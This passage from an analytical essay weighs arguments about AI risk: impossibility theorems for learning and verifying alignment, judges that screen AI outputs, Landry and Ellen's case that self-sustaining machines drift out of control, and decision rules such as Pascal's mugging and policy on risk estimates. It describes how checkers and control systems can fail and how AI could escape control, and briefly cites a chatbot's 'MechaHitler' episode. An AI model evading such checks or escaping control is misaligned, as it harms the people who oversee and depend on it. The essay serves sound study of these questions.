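*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more precise argument. It disputes the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, not the risk of catastrophe. But if machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in any feasible time, as the paper argues, people have less reason to fear such AI.

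They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to situations as a person might. The program only has to do slightly better than choosing responses at random. If a person might give 10 of the 1,000 possible responses to a situation, a random choice will be one of those 10 in 1% of cases, so the program has to succeed in slightly more than 1%.

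Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They argue that it is intractable, which means that the time needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could finish. Their proof uses a puzzle that has nothing to do with people. You receive strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Someone promises you that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. An earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this puzzle is intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption similar to P ≠ NP. The argument then runs:

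1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were people's responses.
3. If a short program predicts the labels perfectly, the method will find a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, the method cannot find one.
4. So anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method many times and testing the resulting programs on new strings.
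5. But nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, so no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems companies build in the near future will be at best "decoys", however impressive they seem.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the mistake in line 2. The method in line 1 only has to learn how people behave, so it might fail on arbitrary strings and labels. The proof uses the same letter for both kinds of data, which makes the switch easy to miss. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a method could exploit, such as chess players following the rules of chess. If we instead defined AI-by-Learning as learning from any examples, the proof would work, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything.

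Guerzhoy also showed that the argument proves too much. If we replace people's responses with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same proof implies that no computer could feasibly learn to classify those photographs. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Attributing that result to luck would not save the proof, because the proof applies equally to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is plainly easy.

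None of this shows that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. Some behaviour is not, since nobody could learn to predict the messages that people encrypt with a secret random key. A defender of the theorem would have to show that the unlearnable part matters. She would also have to explain why a machine must imitate people to be dangerous, given that chess programs beat every human player without playing like a human.

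Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a more general check. Suppose someone believes that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Evolution is a physical process that produced people, so she must either give up her belief or hold that something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. This check has limits too, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to work with, which a company does not have.

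Arguments from impossibility theorems often confuse the hardest cases of a problem with the cases people care about. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently difficult for computers, because the general problem of deciding what follows from a set of axioms is as hard as such problems can be. That difficulty applies to arbitrary statements, but mathematicians don't choose statements arbitrarily, and AI systems have since proved some that people had failed to prove.

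These replies suggest three questions to ask about any impossibility theorem for AI. What do words such as "every" and "any" cover? Do the theorem's idealised systems and tasks resemble real ones? Would the same proof rule out something that already exists?

### Rice's theorem and the undecidability of alignment

The pessimistic arguments often start from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that some programs have and others don't, as long as the property depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written. One example is whether a program ever prints the letter X. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

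No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever do something harmful. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

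An AI system is a program. If being aligned, or always behaving as people intend, can be defined precisely, it is a non-trivial property of what a program does, so no program can sort all possible AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further. They conclude from the work of Gödel and Turing that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable", and propose that AI agents with different aims should keep one another in check.

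Rice's theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It implies that every checker fails to classify some program correctly. It doesn't imply that every checker fails on the same program, let alone that a company's new model is that program. Some programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and stops.

A checker can also return "don't know". Suppose a company's checker approves only programs that it can prove safe, and the company runs only approved programs. Rice's theorem then implies that the checker will fail to approve some safe programs, but not that it will approve a harmful one. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, but the main obstacles are its size and the lack of a precise definition of harm.

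Engineers can build something without having a test that would recognise every possible example of it, so the lack of a general test for safety does not show that safe AI is impossible. If it did, the same reasoning would rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-like competence across many kinds of task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no program can reliably certify that a system has AGI, but it does not follow that AGI is impossible. Pessimists would not welcome that conclusion either, because it would mean there was no AGI to fear.

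Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims a similar limit for every finite system of rules that is sufficiently expressive, including AI systems, legal systems and economic models. The proof is doubtful because it assumes that a program can always decide whether a statement follows from the rules by listing all the derivations. If the list never ends, the program can confirm that a statement follows, but not that it doesn't. Even if the proof were sound, we could conclude little about AI in particular from a theorem this broad, since courts work tolerably well under the same limit.

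Roman Yampolskiy's argument, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs from an interview, relies less on a single theorem. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Proofs about software never give complete certainty, especially if the system rewrites itself, and people would not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

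The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas Yampolskiy's premises show only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A system without a guarantee may be very dangerous or hardly dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, people have about a 37% chance of getting through a century. At 0.01% a year, they have about a 99% chance. Over unlimited time, any constant risk leads to disaster, but that is equally true of asteroids and nuclear war in a world without AI. Yampolskiy's point about having no second chance is a good reason to want the yearly risk to be very low, but it isn't evidence of how high that risk is.

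### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They reply that engineers don't have to build arbitrary systems. Engineers can start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many different aligned systems this way.

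Their main example needs a system that always stops and a "judge", a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the system's output, the system returns a harmless standard response instead. Every final output is then acceptable by the judge's standard, whatever happens inside the system. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations.

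The guarantee fails if the system might never stop, because the judge might never receive an output to examine. This can easily happen with AI agents, which run a model repeatedly until they finish a task, because the series of runs might never end even though each run does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a limit on the number of steps, or a penalty that increases with time until it exceeds any possible reward.

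This resolves the undecidability, as Melo and colleagues claim in their title, but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. They assume that someone can write the judge, which they acknowledge is the main practical difficulty. They also acknowledge that a system that always stops need not be aligned, since it may do harm before it stops. Stopping only makes it possible in principle to check whether the system is aligned. One way to check is to try every input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits. Their method also needs a harmless response to every input, and a system landing an aircraft may not have one. Finally, a judge that examines one output at a time could approve each step of a harmful plan.

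Systems that change themselves create a further difficulty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check a general AI system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend the check to every change the system might make to itself. A second AI system that supervised the first would need its own supervisor, and so on endlessly. Because the argument is about every possible change, developers could still allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. The paper counts this as a compromise between safety and generality, which seems right, because the system would have to give up any improvement it could not prove safe. The theorem does not show how much the system would lose in practice.

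### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that takes account of what people assume about an AI system. It uses three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

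The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, an AI system A judges whether programs stop, and always answers in finite time. A program G runs A on G's own code, then runs forever if A answers that G stops, and stops immediately otherwise.

1. If A answered that G stops, G would run forever, and A would be wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it does not give that answer.
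3. So G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops. But A can never give this answer, so A is not human-level. Developers could train a new system to answer correctly about G, but another program would cause the same problem for the new system.

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every machine. Their theorem applies only to a system that makes no mistakes and that someone trusts. It also avoids the main gap in Lucas's argument by explicitly assuming that the machine is accurate, whereas Lucas claimed that people can see this. But the person's proof then depends on her being right to trust A, since G may run forever if A is not accurate. Without that trust, she can prove only a conditional claim, which A can prove too. Putnam made this objection to Lucas.

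The result depends even more on the definition of "human-level", which requires a system to solve every problem that a person can provably solve, including problems about the system's own answers. People fail this test too. Suppose a machine will switch on a light unless Ann predicts that it will. Her friends trust her never to make a false prediction, so they can work out that the light will come on, but Ann cannot predict this without making it false. She therefore isn't a human-level reasoner under this definition, even though she doesn't lack intelligence.

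Loosening the definition of accuracy does not remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and give probabilities that need only be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, yet the system always answers "don't know" about it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

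The theorem extends to systems that check whether programs are harmful. For any accurate and trusted checker that is itself harmless, there is a program that people can classify but the checker cannot. Since the checker is accurate, it answers "don't know" instead of approving something harmful. A company could accept a checker that sometimes refuses a harmless program.

### The case that lasting safety is impossible

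Forrest Landry, who has a background in analytic philosophy, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that no AI able to sustain itself could remain safe for people in the long run. Their argument does not require an AI with bad goals:

1. Machines that no longer need people must make their own replacement parts and run the mines and factories that supply them.
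2. The parts and their code vary, and the variants that help to keep such parts in existence will become more common.
3. The conditions that suit machines differ from those that people need. Making hardware, for example, takes temperatures that would kill a person.
4. A control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the parts' effects on the world, so it cannot stop this process.
5. So the machines will gradually change the Earth until people cannot live on it.

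Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Line 4 is the weakest. A thermostat tracks hardly anything about the air in a room, yet it keeps the room at 20 degrees. A control system can't correct every effect, but it may be able to correct the ones that would kill people. Ellen recognises that the argument has to show that people need more control than is possible. Ellen grants that machines can measure and regulate temperature, but says that countless other conditions would escape control. To complete the argument, Landry and Ellen would have to show that at least one of these conditions would become deadly before anyone could detect and reverse it.

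The argument also seems to rule out long-lived human bodies. A body contains trillions of cells that vary and multiply, and it cannot monitor most of what they do. Some cells escape control and cause cancer, but most people live for decades. Ellen replies that natural selection favours the immune system because it helps bodies survive and reproduce. Safeguards that protect people would only hold the machines back, so selection would tend to remove them. This is a real difference, but whether selection would remove the safeguards depends on how strong they are and how accurately the machines copy their code, and the argument does not settle either.

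One critic answered that a well-designed AI would foresee the danger and use error-correcting codes to prevent harmful variation. Ellen replied that such codes can restore a damaged bit but cannot be used to determine whether a change in a whole network's behaviour is an error. That is a fair answer to a critic who treats error correction as a complete solution, but it does not rule out other safeguards.

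Ellen complains that safety researchers tend to skip the reasoning and judge whether the conclusion is believable. A grant evaluator warned Ellen that belief bias would stop most of these researchers from even reading a formal proof. They have a motive to disbelieve it, since it would make much of their work pointless. But one commenter pointed out that a researcher in the discussion had often said how useful it would be to have hard evidence that an approach was doomed. Not everyone dismissed the work either, and it received a grant of $170,000.

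Landry and Ellen were also reluctant to simply publish the formal argument and let others judge it, because they doubted that readers would follow its unfamiliar language carefully. A reader who hasn't been able to check a proof doesn't have to accept it, but she should then call its conclusion unproven rather than false.

Researchers can test whether they are judging an argument fairly by imagining the same reasoning with a conclusion they would welcome. Suppose someone argued that people will always maintain the machines they like best, that friendly variants will therefore become more common, and that no control system could stop AI from becoming safe. Most safety researchers would ask how strong this selection is and what might counteract it. They can ask the same about line 4 without being prejudiced against its conclusion.

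Researchers have much less reason to reject Landry and Ellen's argument for its conclusion alone than Zeno's readers had to reject his. People who could not answer Zeno could still see things move, but nobody has ever kept self-sustaining machines under control for centuries. Researchers who believe this is possible are relying on general confidence in engineering, which is some evidence but not nearly enough to show that Landry and Ellen must be wrong.

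## Should an argument one does not believe still change what one does?

A person can disbelieve a conclusion and still have good reason to act on the chance that it is true. For example, most people who buy fire insurance do not expect their houses to burn.

Suppose an amateur geologist shows a homeowner an argument that the hill behind her house will slip next winter. She can find no flaw in it, but the hill has stood for centuries, so she puts the chance of a landslide at 3%, which includes the chance that the hill slips even if the argument is unsound. A landslide would destroy her house, which is worth £400,000. She can do nothing, dig a drain for £2,000 that would halve the risk, or build a wall for £50,000 that would remove it. The table shows the price of each choice plus the average loss that would remain.

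| Her credence in a landslide | Do nothing | Dig the drain | Build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £400 | £2,200 | £50,000 |
| 3% | £12,000 | £8,000 | £50,000 |
| 30% | £120,000 | £62,000 | £50,000 |

At 3% she should dig the drain but not build the wall. The drain is worth its price at any credence above 1%, and the wall becomes the better choice above 24%. At 3% the drain saves her £6,000 on average, so she should refuse it if the builder asks for £7,000. This assumes that losing £400,000 is exactly 200 times as bad as losing £2,000. If losing the house would ruin her, she should be willing to pay somewhat more.

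If she had rounded her 3% down to zero because she disbelieved the argument, she would have done nothing, which is £4,000 worse on average than digging the drain.

### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic gives strange results when the stakes can grow without limit. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that this is much less believable, because the man probably doesn't have that much money.

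The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the claim that the man has these powers and will use them to keep any promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which comes to an expected 100 days, 99 more than the one happy day the wallet is worth to Pascal. Pascal admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

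The mugger could have named a reward large enough to make up for any credence Pascal named, however small. Someone who follows expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be will therefore base all her decisions on the most extravagant stories. The reward is finite, so the problem does not depend on the puzzles about infinity that affect Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

Pascal could have stuck to his reply about the money. If his credence in a promise fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But this defence works only when the stakes depend on the mugger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magical powers.

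### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than the certainty of something modestly good, however tiny the chance. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A series of trades shows why:

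1. You have a guarantee of one more happy year of life.
2. Someone offers you a 99% chance of a thousand happy years instead.
3. You can then exchange that for a chance 1% smaller than before of a thousand times as many years, and so on.
4. After 2,300 trades, your chance of getting anything is below one in ten billion.

If you accept every trade and think you have ended up better off, you are reckless. If you refuse one, you are timid, because you pass up an enormous gain to avoid a very small extra risk, and you would have refused however large the gain was. If you accept every trade but deny that the last prospect is better than the first, you think A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

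Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness. His main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and giving it to speculative research with a tiny chance of creating astronomically many happy lives. He argues that preferring the research is less strange than what people must accept to avoid it. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by holding that each additional life adds less value as the total approaches a ceiling. The value of a new life then depends on how close the total already is to the ceiling, so her choice of charity could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

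Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake. He points out that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death when they didn't need to. His rule deals with the mugger, but Pruss (2022) found a difficulty with it. Suppose a game has a million equally likely results, in which the player loses a dollar, breaks even, or wins one dollar, two dollars and so on. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a probability of one in a million, so someone who ignores all such results has nothing left to consider. She could instead ignore improbable results only until their total probability reaches some limit, but then she has to decide whether to start with the smallest prizes or the largest.

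Monton rejects a rule for making decisions because of what it implies, much as Moore rejected Russell's assumption about knowledge. Wilkinson replies that rejecting the rule has worse implications. Beckstead and Thomas prove that the alternatives have implausible consequences too, so the mugger case alone is not enough to justify Monton's rejection of the rule.

### Why a few percent is different

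The homeowner can dig her drain without settling this dispute. Anyone who treated a 3% chance as zero would be willing to play Russian roulette with a 40-chamber revolver, so a sensible version of Monton's rule must set its threshold far lower. The drain is also worth digging just to protect an ordinary house, whereas the mugger's offer is attractive only because the reward is astronomical.

Often, people can also find out more about a risk of a few percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Early that year, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

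But the few percent has to be an honest estimate. People sometimes say "1%" when they mean "almost certainly not", and someone who really puts the probability at one in a billion has no reason to dig a drain.

One person may barely be able to change a risk even when the risk is a few percent. If AI catastrophe has a 3% chance and a donation reduces that chance by a billionth of its value, the donation has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where one vote is very unlikely to decide the result but few people think that voters are victims of a mugging. A government can change the risk much more than one person can, so it has less reason to worry about being mugged.

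### One long argument or many perspectives

The homeowner knew her credence was 3%. With an abstract argument, people may not know whether to assign it a credence of 3% or 0.03%, and the right action may depend on which it is. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two ways of deciding in such cases.

In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes her best guess about each part, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it seems. Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle in space. A sequence thinker might cut her estimate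 of the space charity's value by 95% because it is speculative, cut it several more times, and still choose it because the possible benefit is so large. A cluster thinker would count that calculation as one uncertain point in the charity's favour. She would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as important.

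Karnofsky supports cluster thinking for final decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death has ten steps, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the right figure for one step were 1 in 100,000, the result would be far too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. He cannot safely correct for being drunk by adjusting the numbers, because he would be using the same impaired judgement. He is safer with a rule that no such argument may move him far from normal behaviour.

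This explains how Karnofsky can tell someone that he sees no problem with their reasoning and still give it little weight. To change his mind, they have to make the argument less uncertain, for example by supporting an estimate better or by reaching the same conclusion in a different way. Showing again that nobody has found a flaw isn't enough. But if the argument for the space charity is right, the cap will lead a cluster thinker to give the charity far too little, which Beckstead and Thomas would call timid. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now thinks extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much work lay behind them. He thinks most people need more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to discuss.

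Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) is about what to believe rather than how much an argument may affect a decision. He advises people to believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be right. The group should consist of people whom many others would recognise as reliable, since those who merely impress you probably share your blind spots. In his example, the world's cleverest creationist debates an ordinary high-school student. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because whether he can answer the arguments is much weaker evidence than what trustworthy people think.

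Beckstead also gives people's opinions more weight than the reasons they offer. Villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes, and then fed the children the rest of the liver. The children benefited from the vitamin A in the liver they ate. A critic could have refuted the theory about eye drops and wrongly concluded that the custom was useless.

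Beckstead's method does not require you to agree with what those people currently think, because they may lack your evidence. He suggests trying to persuade a broad range of them, which is a harder test than beating them in an argument. He thinks his approach is weakest when people will not consider the arguments carefully, or when a bet against common opinion could bring large gains at little risk and people will soon learn who was right. A start-up may fit the second case, but a warning about AI catastrophe does not, because if the warning is right, people may not find out in time.

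### Should governments use estimates of AI risk?

The economist Charles Jones applies something like the homeowner's arithmetic to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. This argument is clearly not a Pascal's mugging, but it does depend on the assumed 1% risk.

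Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe two good ways to support a probability. Insurers use records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and observations of many small impacts to calculate the risk from large asteroids. Human extinction by AI is not similar enough to any past event, and nobody has a reliable theory of it, so forecasters can only guess.

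A forecaster's good record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Detecting this fault from her scores would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So we could not tell from her record whether her 1% for extinction should have been one in a million. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

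Commenting on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make the risk worse. He added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Beckstead makes a similar point about people who say they are suspending judgement on the distant future but act as if their effect on it were almost exactly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

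Their rule also excludes too much. The homeowner's drain would be useless if the hill were stable, so it would fail their test. But even if she knew only that the chance of a landslide was between 2% and 20%, she should still dig it, because it is the best of her three choices throughout that range. An unreliable estimate is a problem only when different figures within the plausible range would justify different decisions. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from almost zero to well above 10%. That range makes it very unclear whether halting development would be justified, but leaves much less doubt about whether governments should pay for safety research.

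Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends giving probabilities to unique events. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks these probabilities can be useful in policy alongside other tools such as scenario planning. The probabilities also let people check who has predicted AI progress well.

### Resilience and its limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments mainly build resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm from whatever goes wrong. Governments would fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, set up early warning systems and require companies to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures will help no matter what AI turns out to be like. They also cautiously favour promoting competition and the open release of models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent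 AI harder to control.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a policy would need ever stricter controls, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. It could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, by contrast, would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access may help in the short run and that the American government has been bad at building resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

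Resilience is least useful against extinction, the outcome that worries people most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that rebuilding institutions cannot reverse extinction, so people have to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's early warnings and research could help with prevention, but someone would still need the power to act on a warning.

They also expect companies to prevent much of the danger by not giving control of important tasks to a system that misbehaves in minor ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the least careful users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals formally deciding to adopt it. After Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, its owners soon put it back into service, and millions of people kept asking it questions.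 These cases weaken the claim that organisations will always test AI carefully before using it, though asking a chatbot for advice is far from giving it control.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments start now to build the capacity to oversee powerful AI, because that capacity takes years to develop. A government could start without believing that catastrophe is likely. If it waited for convincing evidence, it might not have the staff or legal powers to respond when the evidence arrived.

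### Keep looking for the flaw

Suppose the homeowner could also pay a surveyor £500 to tell her for certain, before winter, whether the hill will slip. She would then build the wall only if she needed it. At a credence of 3%, her average cost would be £500 plus 3% of £50,000, or £2,000, compared with £8,000 for digging the drain without a survey. At 0.1%, the survey would cost more on average than doing nothing. Real investigations are rarely so conclusive, but looking for the flaw in an argument can be better than acting on its conclusion or dismissing it.

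In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky similarly recommends promoting new ideas so that others test and improve them. He thinks most new ideas are flawed but often contain an important insight, so promoting one can be worthwhile even when quietly acting on it as it stands would do harm.

A researcher who disbelieves an argument but can't refute it should record it as unrefuted and note how likely she thinks the conclusion is, which premises she doubts most and which objections she has tried. If she records it as refuted, the next reader may not look for the flaw.

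The record also matters because weak evidence can add up. In the earlier example of the careful readers, an argument that survived their scrutiny raised a credence from 1% to 5.7%. A second independent argument of the same strength would raise it to about 27%, and a third to about 69%. A researcher who dismisses each argument and returns to 1% before hearing the next will never notice this accumulation. If the three arguments share a doubtful premise, however, they are not independent and the final credence should be much lower, so she also needs to record each argument's premises.
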